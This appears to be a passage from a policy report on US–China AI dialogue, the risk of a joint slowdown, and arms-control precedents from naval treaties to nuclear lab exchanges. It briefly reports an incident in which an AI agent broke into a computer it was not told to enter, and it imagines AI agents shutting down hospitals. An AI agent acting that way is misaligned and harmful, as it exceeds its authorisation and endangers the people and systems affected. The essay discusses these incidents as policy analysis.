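It is also hard to blame the calls to slow AI on anything said in the talks, because the main session in New York took place on 20 September, almost eight weeks after the letter and eight days after Amodei's essay. The influence seems to have run mostly the other way. In the week before Xi's visit, the Los Angeles Times reported that growing alarm about AI was adding to the pressure on Trump to secure a diplomatic breakthrough with China.

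That alarm could have produced a hasty concession. A president who hosts a rival during a public scare needs a result to announce, and a promise to slow down would have pleased the people who were most frightened. In September, Trump instead announced the dialogue and the incident channel. American officials got a result without agreeing to slow down, since neither measure limits what an American company may build.

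The November meeting gives the sceptics better evidence. According to Mint, which carried a Bloomberg report, Trump told Fox News that he had spoken with Xi about AI and that both leaders wanted regulations. He had spent much of September denouncing regulation, so this remark, made straight after talking to Xi, suggests that his public position had softened. It is the closest thing on record to the effect that sceptics predict. But he did not explain which regulations he meant. He may have been referring to the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described the next day, which would not slow civilian development. He also had domestic reasons to change his views after September, including further incidents and an accord he had just sponsored. The remark would be much stronger evidence if an American proposal to limit training had followed it.

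### Definitions that stop a training run

Agreeing on shared definitions is a less obvious route to a slowdown than requesting one directly, but probably a more realistic one. Any useful dialogue has to establish what each side means by terms such as "loss of control". The Chinese security scholar Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries' shared risk terms should also cover when developers slow or halt training. Defining those terms would lead the two governments to discuss limits without either having to ask explicitly for a slowdown.

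Suppose the two governments agree that a company has lost control of an AI agent once it breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter. If that definition only determined when one government warns the other, the Hugging Face attack would have led to a message to Beijing. Under a rule like Liu's, the attack could have obliged OpenAI to stop training until it met some agreed condition. OpenAI did pause training after the attack, but it decided for itself when to resume.

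The rule could also hurt the United States more than China, even if it applied the same wording to both. American companies run the most advanced agents, so they are likely to have more of the incidents that trigger the rule. Reporters, outside evaluators and victims also publicise those incidents. A Chinese company that kept a break-in quiet could go on training. This is the best reason for race-to-win advocates to worry about apparently harmless technical discussions, and it would apply even if the Chinese participants acted in good faith.

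So far this is only a risk. Liu's proposal is one scholar's idea, and nothing in the published results of the September or November summits resembles it. American negotiators could also guard against the risk with carefully drafted terms that cover incident reporting and leave each country to decide what its own companies do next.

### Who would be pressing whom

Chinese state media took the American calls for a slowdown as an attack on China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily described the companies' support for Amodei as a coordinated response to Chinese competition, meant "to blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry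 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The suspicion has some basis. Amodei asked for coordination and tighter chip controls in the same essay, and he wanted the United States to keep its lead throughout. From Beijing's point of view, he was asking China to accept limits on its progress and remain behind. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, made the related complaint that it was unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate.

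If Beijing sees a joint slowdown as a trap, the United States would be the side asking for one. American supporters of a deal mostly assume this. Smith argues that Americans need to make China "properly scared" of AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Both consider how to move a reluctant China, whereas the sceptics picture the United States giving way to Chinese demands.

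The talks could still do harm. If American officials came to want a joint slowdown badly, China could demand concessions, probably on chips, in return for agreeing to one, without having pushed for it.

Beijing could also dislike a joint slowdown but welcome one that applied only to American companies. If it wanted that, however, it would be odd for China Daily to question the motives of Amodei, Altman and Musk, who were among the Americans best placed to bring about a slowdown in the United States. The newspaper still supported the planned dialogue, and wrote that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. On this evidence, Beijing is willing to talk about AI risk but suspicious of proposals to slow down.

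### The option that refusing talks would remove

Engagement advocates reply that a domestic slowdown is harder to defend if China has agreed to nothing in return. Suppose a group of AI agents shut down several hospitals and Congress demanded an immediate halt to training. A president who had refused all talks would have to choose between stopping alone, which could help China, and continuing with systems the public no longer trusted. A president already in talks with China could at least propose that both countries stop, and might already have some way to check that China had done so.

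The New Indian Express describes a formal model of this problem by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In the model two players race towards a powerful technology. Their choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control and how sure they are that the prize exists. Four situations can follow:

- In "Safe Harmony", both players pause.
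- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

Talks have most to offer in "Trust", because a verified promise could remove the fear that keeps both players racing. Race-to-win advocates tend to assume a slowdown would lead to "Subversion", as Bessent did when he said China would not pause. In the model, the players can leave that situation if the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. If the model is right, sharing evidence about incidents with Beijing could do more to make a slowdown safe than another round of export controls. But the model is simplified and has only two players, and nobody knows which of its four situations the United States and China are in.

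Some advocates of a slowdown think the United States doesn't need China's agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with domestic rules and extending them internationally later, partly because a US slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less capable American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead. If they are right, refusing to talk to China would give up less than engagement advocates suppose. It would also do less to prevent a slowdown, since campaigners could demand one without waiting for China to agree.

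A joint slowdown would also have to be verifiable, which it currently is not. *Silly* calls it national suicide to rely on China's word about AI weapons, because developers can work behind sealed networks that outsiders cannot see into. The New Indian Express makes a similar objection to Amodei's comparison with SALT. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering users' questions. This is a good argument against signing a slowdown agreement now, but a weaker one against talks, because the two governments would have to work together to develop and test any inspection method that both could trust.

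If an agreement with China would make a slowdown easier to defend, then the sceptics are right that talks would make one more likely. Engagement advocates regard that as a benefit, since the president would still be free to decline. But for someone who opposes any slowdown, even one that China verifiably joined, having the option is a reason to avoid the talks. Few of the public statements against slowing down go that far. Trump and Bessent object mainly that China would gain ground.

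## Treaties and hotlines between earlier rivals

The fear that China would gain ground under a joint agreement draws on older treaties as well as forecasts about AI. A week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the historical case in *AI Dialogue with China*. The paper advised the administration to talk with Beijing but sign nothing.

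The reasoning is that a commitment nobody can verify restrains only the government that intends to keep it. The other government can leave openly once its rivals have planned their forces around the limits, as Japan did with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, or it can stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. An AI agreement would face both dangers. The number of parameters (values adjusted during training) in a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it.

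The institute still welcomes dialogue, crisis channels, voluntary norms and even a consensus on military AI, and it praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But it worries that officials who begin by exchanging views may end up accepting limits on American companies, especially if finance ministries run the talks and want something to announce.

But governments pursued both treaties deliberately. The United States called the Washington conference to limit navies, and at the first session Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes named the ships he wanted scrapped. The biological treaty grew out of a British proposal for a ban. The two cases are better evidence for the other half of the argument, that honest signatories put themselves at a disadvantage by complying. Judging that claim requires considering what they would have built without a treaty.

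### The Washington Naval Treaty

The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's limit was 60 percent of the American one, as it was for aircraft carriers (81,000 tons against 135,000). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty also froze fortifications on most Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii.

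The United States gave up the most under the Washington Naval Treaty, forgoing 771,000 tons of capital ships against 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). But the balance between the fleets barely changed. Hoffman (1991), a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, estimates that Japan would have had 55 percent of America's strength without the treaty, five points less than with it. He was arguing for a naval agreement with Moscow, which gave him a reason to judge earlier agreements favorably.

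The treaty's general provisions contain no inspection clause. Foreign observers could count ships but not weigh them. Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, against a limit of 10,000 tons per cruiser. Two American carriers were also 3,000 tons over their limit. Hoffman finds no sign that the extra tonnage in Japan's cruisers decided any battle.

The treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936, although R Street writes that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction. Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934, according to EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties*, but the treaty required two years' notice. Japanese designers started work on the 72,000-ton *Yamato* class in 1934, and the navy laid down the first of these battleships in 1937, when the United States was also free to build ships that size.

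R Street's description better fits one short period. The United States, Britain and France signed another limitation treaty in 1936, without Japan. Japan then laid down two 25,000-ton carriers in 1937 and 1938. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history for the US Navy, judge that freedom from the limits helped Japanese designers balance speed, defensive armament and aircraft capacity. Congress did not authorise a fleet above the old treaty strength until May 1938, so for well over a year Japan was building without the limits that American policy still followed. But by 1939 the United States had more ships under construction than Japan.

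R Street also leaves out why Japan defected. Roger Dingman, a historian of the treaties, describes Japan's internal dispute over them in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. When the government accepted the 60 percent ratio, Vice Admiral Kanji Kato swore that "war with America starts today!" and he built a faction that demanded 70. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi forced a second treaty past the admirals in 1930, and a gunman shot him six weeks after his victory. Kato's allies then drove supporters of the treaties out of influential posts, and by 1935 Japan was demanding parity. The navy resented the ratio because it fixed Japan's inferiority by treaty. An AI agreement that kept China permanently behind would give its Chinese opponents a similar grievance, and some Chinese experts already suspect that Washington wants to keep China behind.

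### What held American shipbuilding back

A limit holds a country back only if the country would otherwise have exceeded it, and for most of the period the United States was far below its limits. In 1936 Japan had 79,000 of its permitted 81,000 tons of carriers, while the American fleet was more than 50,000 tons short of its allowance. From 1923 to 1932, Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines.

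*The BNY in the Inter-War Era*, a history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, counts 40 American ships built between 1920 and 1932, totalling 197,670 tons. Britain built 148 ships and Japan 104, and each more than doubled the American tonnage. Until 1930 the treaties did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so they cannot have stopped the United States from matching Japan in these types. Congress and three presidents chose not to fund the ships. Before the conference met, Congress had rejected Woodrow Wilson's 1919 plan for a larger navy and slowed his earlier one.

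Battleships are the exception. Senator David Walsh, who chaired the Naval Affairs Committee, calculated that under the treaty the United States destroyed 30 vessels worth about $300 million. Eleven of them were battleships and battlecruisers still under construction, and Congress might otherwise have paid to finish some.

Walsh (1944), in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, also complained that the treaty "lulled" the country "into sleep". If he was right, an agreement can weaken a country even in areas it doesn't restrict, because voters and legislators stop worrying. With AI, Congress might lose interest in chip controls or power stations because the two presidents had signed an agreement about safety. Hoffman thinks this kind of argument reverses cause and effect, and that the treaties were a symptom of the public's mood. The budget cuts of 1919 and 1920 support him,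 though the treaty may still have prolonged a mood it didn't create.

Guam offers rough evidence that Congress would neglect a Pacific base even without the treaty. American planners wanted to fortify the island in 1919, and the treaty ended that plan. In February 1939, more than two years after the treaty had expired and with Japan at war in China, the House of Representatives voted 205 to 168 to remove $5 million for harbour works there. The government had also spent almost nothing on fortifying Hawaii, although the treaty had always allowed it.

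The limits even helped the US Navy. Its general board ranked battleship modernisation first among its requests and carriers last. Because the treaty stopped battleship construction, the navy turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, forerunners of the ships that won the Pacific war. Pearlman (2010), reviewing John Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, accepts Kuehn's argument that the treaty left the navy stronger by 1941. Dingman agrees that treaty and budget limits made American admirals more inventive, while Japan wasted money on the *Yamato* class once it was free to build what it liked. Nobody planned this in 1922, and no negotiator should count on a limit on AI having a similar side effect. But the navy's gains contradict R Street's claim that the treaty shifted the competition in the defector's favour. The historian Phillips O'Brien (2017) is more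 measured, calling the agreements "useful, if limited, exercises in arms restraint" in *The Washington Treaty era, 1919–1936*.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's overview, *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The treaty has no inspectors. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) explains that a government that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto on the Council.

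The negotiators knew about this weakness. Non-aligned countries had pressed for strict verification, but in 1971 the Soviet government agreed to a ban only if strict verification was left out, and the American and British governments gave way. According to Cross (2021), American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept any on-site checks, and the American negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement".

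Moscow broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. The Atlantic Council puts the number of people employed in its secret programme at about 60,000, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest ever. The United States and Britain did not formally accuse Moscow of a breach until May 1990, eighteen years after the signing. According to a 2013 account from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, a senior scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, delivered the written denial to the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

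R Street is right about detection, then, but less convincing about what the treaty caused. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since about 1928, and that its leaders decided between 1969 and 1971, before they signed the treaty, to build a second programme around genetic engineering. They had their own reasons. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for a science that Stalin and Khrushchev had badly damaged, and believed he could get it by promising weapons. The General Staff thought the military balance favoured the United States. The documents are still secret and Zilinskas relies heavily on interviews with former weapons scientists, but nothing in his account suggests that the Soviet Union would have held back if the United States had refused to sign.

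The treaty did not disarm the United States either, because President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons more than two years earlier, on 25 November 1969. He added toxins the following February. He gave up a working arsenal. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* lists anthrax, tularemia and botulinum toxin among the agents that the army had ready for use in bomblets and spray tanks. R Street says that countries which complied held back their programmes while the Soviet Union built its own, but the United States had already chosen to end its programme.

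The convention did take away America's option of restarting its biological weapons program, but this was not much of a loss because American leaders already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. A false sense of security is a more plausible harm, since a government that trusts a treaty may spend less on vaccines and spying. R Street says the honest parties never saw the cheating coming, but it offers no evidence that they would have watched more closely without a treaty. Even with the cheating, the convention had the benefit of letting Washington and London accuse Moscow of a breach merely for making biological weapons, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use.

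### The hotline and the test ban

Both camps like the hotline as a precedent. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 they signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up a direct emergency link between the two governments. According to the negotiating history published by FAS, American negotiators had in mind military crises that moved too fast for normal diplomacy. The two governments modernised the link in 1971, 1984 and 1988. The agreement did not limit any weapons, and neither government could gain an advantage by secretly breaking it.

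R Street says the hotline was valuable for keeping adversaries in contact, not for producing arms control treaties. But on the day of the signing, President John F. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament" and hoped that "other more encompassing measures" would follow. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within weeks, in August 1963, and prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Geneva committee where the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated the hotline was later renamed and produced the Biological Weapons Convention. Someone who fears that talks with a rival lead to treaties could cite the hotline as an example.

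Yet an honest government could accept the test ban. Other countries can detect the radioactive debris from an explosion in the open air, and the treaty left out underground tests, which were much harder to tell from earthquakes. Both countries could therefore keep testing weapons underground, and they could also keep building them. So one step did lead to another in 1963, but each government could check for itself whether the other was complying with the second.

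McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department before he moved to AI, draws a different lesson from these dates. He says that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations had "zero substantive results" until the Cuban crisis frightened both governments into agreement. This is nearly right about treaties between the two powers, with modest exceptions. Both countries signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on a continent where neither had weapons to give up. Both also stopped testing in late 1958 without a binding agreement, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961.

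But signed agreements are a narrow measure of what negotiations achieve. PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work on nuclear disarmament, says that people had been proposing and drafting plans for a hotline since 1954, and that the crisis supplied the "final, compelling impetus". The Geneva committee had also been meeting since earlier in 1962. When the two leaders wanted an agreement, their diplomats already had a forum and had thought about the subject, and they finished in eight months. How much the early drafts helped is unknown. Still, McGuire's own example gives a reason to hold talks before a crisis, even if they produce no agreement until it comes.

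### Whether China has had such a crisis

McGuire uses the Cuban missile crisis to explain why Beijing distrusts arms control. He says China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make, though he gives no example of a broken one. He thinks Chinese leaders never had an experience like the 1962 crisis, which gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing a catastrophe. He expects them to treat any limit on Chinese AI as arms control under another name.

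The claim about experience does not account for the 1969 border fighting between China and the Soviet Union, whose forces there were far superior and had tactical nuclear weapons. By late summer Soviet officials were asking other governments how they would react to a war with China, including a pre-emptive strike on its nuclear installations, according to an American intelligence memorandum that Zilinskas quotes. China's leaders therefore faced the possibility of nuclear attack a few years after building their first bomb.

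China's leaders may have learned something else from the 1969 crisis. In 1962 the American and Soviet leaders could each do terrible harm to the other's country, and both had reason to fear their own mistakes. In 1969 China was much weaker than the Soviet Union, and American analysts thought it was deliberately taking a hard line to deter a Soviet attack. A government that believes defiance saved it may not want treaties afterwards. McGuire may therefore be right that Beijing is sceptical but wrong about why. If so, a frightening AI accident might not make Chinese leaders more willing to accept limits, as he supposes it would. They might instead decide that they had to catch up faster.

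### Which precedent fits the AI talks

The older agreements differ in whether outsiders could detect a breach, how soon a breach would benefit the country that committed it, and whether the agreement limited capabilities at all.

| Agreement | What it limited | Whether others could detect a breach | What a breach would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number and size of large warships | Mostly; they could count ships but not weigh them | An advantage after years of building |
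| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Possession of a whole class of weapons | Not reliably; the formal accusation took 18 years | A secret arsenal, useful mainly in war |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Where nuclear tests could take place | Yes, from radioactive debris | Little, since underground tests stayed legal |
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | Yes, by using the line | Nothing |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Nothing so far | A dead line, yes; a concealed incident, often not | Avoided embarrassment, or cover for an attack |
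| A limit on AI training (hypothetical) | Capability | Not reliably at present | Possibly a lead within months |

The dialogue and channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 most resemble the hotline. If China ignored them, the United States would lose some warning of accidents, but it wouldn't have given up any models, chips or training runs in exchange. R Street's warning doesn't apply to such an arrangement, and R Street doesn't claim that it does.

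The understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced in November is a harder case. It would restrict how armed forces use AI, but like violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, violations would be hard to detect, because outsiders cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose a target. R Street listed a consensus on military AI among the safe subjects because it would not constrain American AI development. It could still constrain American commanders while their Chinese counterparts ignored it, although the November understanding is too vague to do that for now.

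Given the current state of verification, a binding limit on training, which some Americans sought in 2026, would be worse than either of R Street's examples. The institute slightly overstates the problem when it says that AI has no equivalent of tonnage. Washington already measures the processing power of data centres in its export rules, and tonnage was also a crude measure of fighting strength. But processing power alone doesn't show what a data centre is being used for.

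Speed is the larger difference. McGuire says that the capability of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, it would increase 64-fold in two years, the notice period in the naval treaty. He also says China is only eight months behind. If both countries agreed to stop but China secretly continued at its old pace, it could catch up in eight months, probably long before a defector exposed the breach, as one exposed the Soviet laboratories. These figures are only a rough guide because "capability" has no agreed unit. But if the American government discovered the breach after two years, it would have no time to respond as it did to Japan.

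R Street's advice to sign nothing would also rule out agreements like the test ban, which limited something that each country could check for itself. A narrow AI agreement of that kind may be possible if engineers can find a limit whose violation outsiders could observe. The history of the biological treaty suggests that American negotiators would be most likely to go wrong when many governments want a text and the rival will sign only without verification, so that the choice is between a weak treaty and none. They faced that choice in 1971 and took the weak treaty, but the United States lost little because Nixon had already given up biological weapons. No American president has given up frontier AI, so the United States would lose far more by accepting a weak treaty on training limits.

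## Sharing nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing

In nuclear safety assistance, one government gives its rival knowledge that makes the rival's weapons less likely to go off by mistake, whereas arms-control treaties require both governments to give something up. This makes safety assistance the closest precedent for sharing AI safety research, and a good test of the sceptics' claim that technology leaks through talks. Washington had to decide whether to help Moscow in the 1960s and Beijing from the early 1980s, and was much more willing to help Moscow.

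### A lock on a bomb

A permissive action link is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The earliest were little more than locks in the control and firing systems. Later versions encrypt information that the warhead needs to detonate properly, so a thief cannot bypass the lock by removing it. Some weapons also wreck themselves if anyone tampers with them.

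The lock protects against people who have the weapon but no permission to use it, such as a rogue officer or a terrorist. It also makes it harder for a crew to arm a weapon by mistake. It does not help if a president gives the order because of a false alarm. Nor does it stop a fire or a plane crash from setting off the conventional explosive inside the warhead, so designers have to deal with that danger in the warhead itself.

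President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe in June 1962. That December, in a speech at a University of Michigan symposium on arms control, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, explained the purpose of the locks and roughly how they worked, but the detailed designs stayed secret. American officials hoped that Moscow would install similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans even if American weapons were secure. It is hard to know how much the speech influenced Soviet engineers, since the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to want tight control of its weapons.

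A speech could be useful because the idea was simple. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed. He found that complex safety technology is much harder to pass on, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review that summarises his work. Engineers from both sides have to work together closely, and each side risks exposing sensitive information, so they need a lot of trust.

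The United States helped Moscow much more after the Soviet Union collapsed, when American weapons laboratories worked directly with Russian ones to secure weapons, materials and facilities. By then Russia had carried out hundreds of nuclear tests and had less to learn from American designers than China did.

### What China asked for

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is the fullest account of the Chinese case. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States developed its first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He championed the exchanges with China, and investigators later suspected his laboratory of losing secrets, so his judgements warrant more caution than his account of what happened when.

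China had already asked for help with nuclear weapon locks in the early 1980s. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, was visiting the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen when his hosts asked about the locks, known as permissive action links. He took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

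The legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons to anyone, or from helping countries without such weapons acquire them. Sharing locks would not have meant handing over weapons, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear power under the treaty. The officials may have read the treaty cautiously, or they may have found a legal objection easier to give than a political one.

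In 1994 Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in broader cooperation on the safety and security of nuclear weapons. Hecker records no separate request for locks in the 1990s, and his team suspected that Russia had already helped China with them. The team also concluded that Chinese designers had put reliability first and left safety mostly to operating procedures. Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design standard under which an accidental detonation at any single point in the explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. They also did not seem to use insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident.

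Hecker recommended weapon safety as one of four subjects for cooperation. The State Department instead limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. According to Hecker, most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

This decision is easier to defend than the refusal to share the locks. An engineer can explain why a weapon should have a coded lock without describing the warhead. But advice on making a warhead one-point safe or changing to a less sensitive explosive would have been advice on warhead design. One-point safety depends on how the warhead's explosive and nuclear parts fit together, and a less sensitive explosive requires redesigning other components.

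China's nuclear test series was meant to make its arsenal more capable as well as safer. In October 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. They carried one out that week without telling him. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whose history of the Chinese programme Hecker cites, says this test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. China did not claim to have demonstrated insensitive explosives, which are less likely to detonate by accident, until July 1996.

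### The laboratory exchanges

The State Department authorised exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in July 1994. Chinese and American steering groups began meeting in 1995, workshops followed in 1996, and joint projects began in 1997. The programme was meant to develop technology for arms control and nonproliferation, help each country understand how the other ran its nuclear facilities, and build lasting professional relationships.

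The participants worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear materials, checking compliance with agreements, monitoring sites cooperatively, and controlling exports. They also worked on energy and the environment. The most important event was a demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute in Beijing. For a week, specialists showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to combine technologies into one system for guarding nuclear material.

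The American government controlled the programme closely. Laboratory scientists had to coordinate all contacts with a group of officials from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the arms control agency. The Energy Department had also refused a Chinese request to visit the Nevada Test Site in 1994, although Americans had been to Lop Nur. Hecker found the bureaucracy stifling. The restrictions kept American scientists away from warhead design, but Los Alamos also lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists as a result.

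Contacts before the formal programme had been looser, and they gave both countries openings for intelligence work. Agnew took rock samples home from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse. His colleagues wanted to know how the ground there transmitted the shock of an explosion, which helps outsiders estimate the size of a test from seismic readings. When five Americans visited Lop Nur and other weapons sites in 1990, three had links to American foreign intelligence analysis. The Chinese were just as discreet. At a banquet in Washington in January 1979, Agnew chatted with a physicist introduced as K. C. Wang, unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on the Chinese bomb.

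Hecker says the October 1994 visit gave Americans more insight into the Chinese weapons establishment than they had ever had. But China conducted a nuclear test during the visit without his knowledge, so his hosts evidently controlled what he saw.

### What the Cox Report alleged

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The companies concerned, Loral and Hughes, later paid fines of $14 million and $32 million.

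That October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. Three years earlier a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, the warhead of an American submarine-launched missile. The evidence also covered six other American warheads. Investigators suspected that the information had come from the Energy Department's laboratories, and the department's counterintelligence chief, Notra Trulock, became a key witness. The committee completed its classified report in January 1999. It concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use elements of those designs in its next missiles.

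On 6 March *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors charged him with moving large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer, but never with giving anything to China. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised when releasing him. In September 2000 the newspaper's editors admitted shortcomings in their coverage, including too little scepticism towards government sources. Hecker has little sympathy for Lee, whose security violations he calls "egregious".

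Scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox Report for making alarming claims without enough context for readers to tell how much China had learned by spying and how much from published sources. The scholars also found that the report got some important facts wrong and drew several unwarranted conclusions.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the Director of Central Intelligence in April 1999, accepted more of the accusation. It found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, and that this had probably helped Chinese designers focus on the most promising approaches. But it thought they had more likely used the information to inform their own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no sign that the stolen data had yet modernised China's deployed missiles. The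 panel also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, including their possible benefits for safety and nonproliferation. According to Hecker, the government ignored this advice.

### Whether the exchanges leaked secrets

The Jeremiah panel's findings make it hard to dismiss the espionage as a political invention, but nobody has publicly shown that the laboratory exchanges were the source, and the dates make it unlikely. The informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshop, so the joint projects of 1997 cannot explain what China already knew. But Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s, so a leak through those earlier contacts is still possible.

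At least one leak did come through personal contact. In December 1997 Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and was not related to Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty to revealing classified laser research to Chinese scientists on a trip to China in 1985. The trip took place nine years before the formal exchanges began, but this is the kind of leak sceptics fear when working experts meet. An interagency committee that approves a meeting's agenda cannot control what scientists say in private.

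Hecker believes that Chinese visitors were less interested in weapons data than in how Americans organised research. He presents this as reassuring, but it might give sceptics a stronger argument, because knowing how to run a good laboratory stays useful for longer than data does. China later rebuilt its weapons establishment around scientific research, much as the United States had done. If Hecker is right, contact strengthened the Chinese programme even where nobody broke a security rule. The exchanges of the 1990s probably contributed little to this, because they dealt with safeguards, and China could learn much more from Chinese scientists returning from American universities and from published descriptions of the American system.

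The programme therefore ended over a suspected leak that nobody had traced to it. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact after the Cox Report, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

### Trying to start again

In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratories, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who then ran Chinese nuclear weapons research, would agree only if a senior American official stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, could get agreement within the Bush administration on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The Obama administration would not put both words in writing either.

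The accusation had hurt people in China too, so the demand was less petty than it looks. Hu told Hecker that the accusation had damaged him and Qian personally, because many Chinese people believed their country's celebrated bomb designers had relied on stolen American work.

Ending the exchanges also failed to isolate Chinese weapons scientists. They had started working with Russian weapons institutes at about the same time as with American ones, and a Chinese letter from June 2020 described the Russian cooperation as continuing. China therefore still had a partner with far more testing experience than its own. Russian publications about the cooperation concentrate on science relevant to weapons and hardly mention the safety and security questions that interested Washington. The United States lost some of its insight into the Chinese programme when its own exchanges ended.

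Civilian cooperation recovered better. American specialists helped secure radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and the two countries later opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Chinese weapons scientists had also kept meeting American academics after the Cox Report, in what Hecker calls Track 1.5 talks. Chinese officials attended some of these alongside scholars. Unofficial contacts have again outlasted official ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official work on nuclear security (NTI 2026). It held an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue with Chinese experts at the training centre in July 2026.

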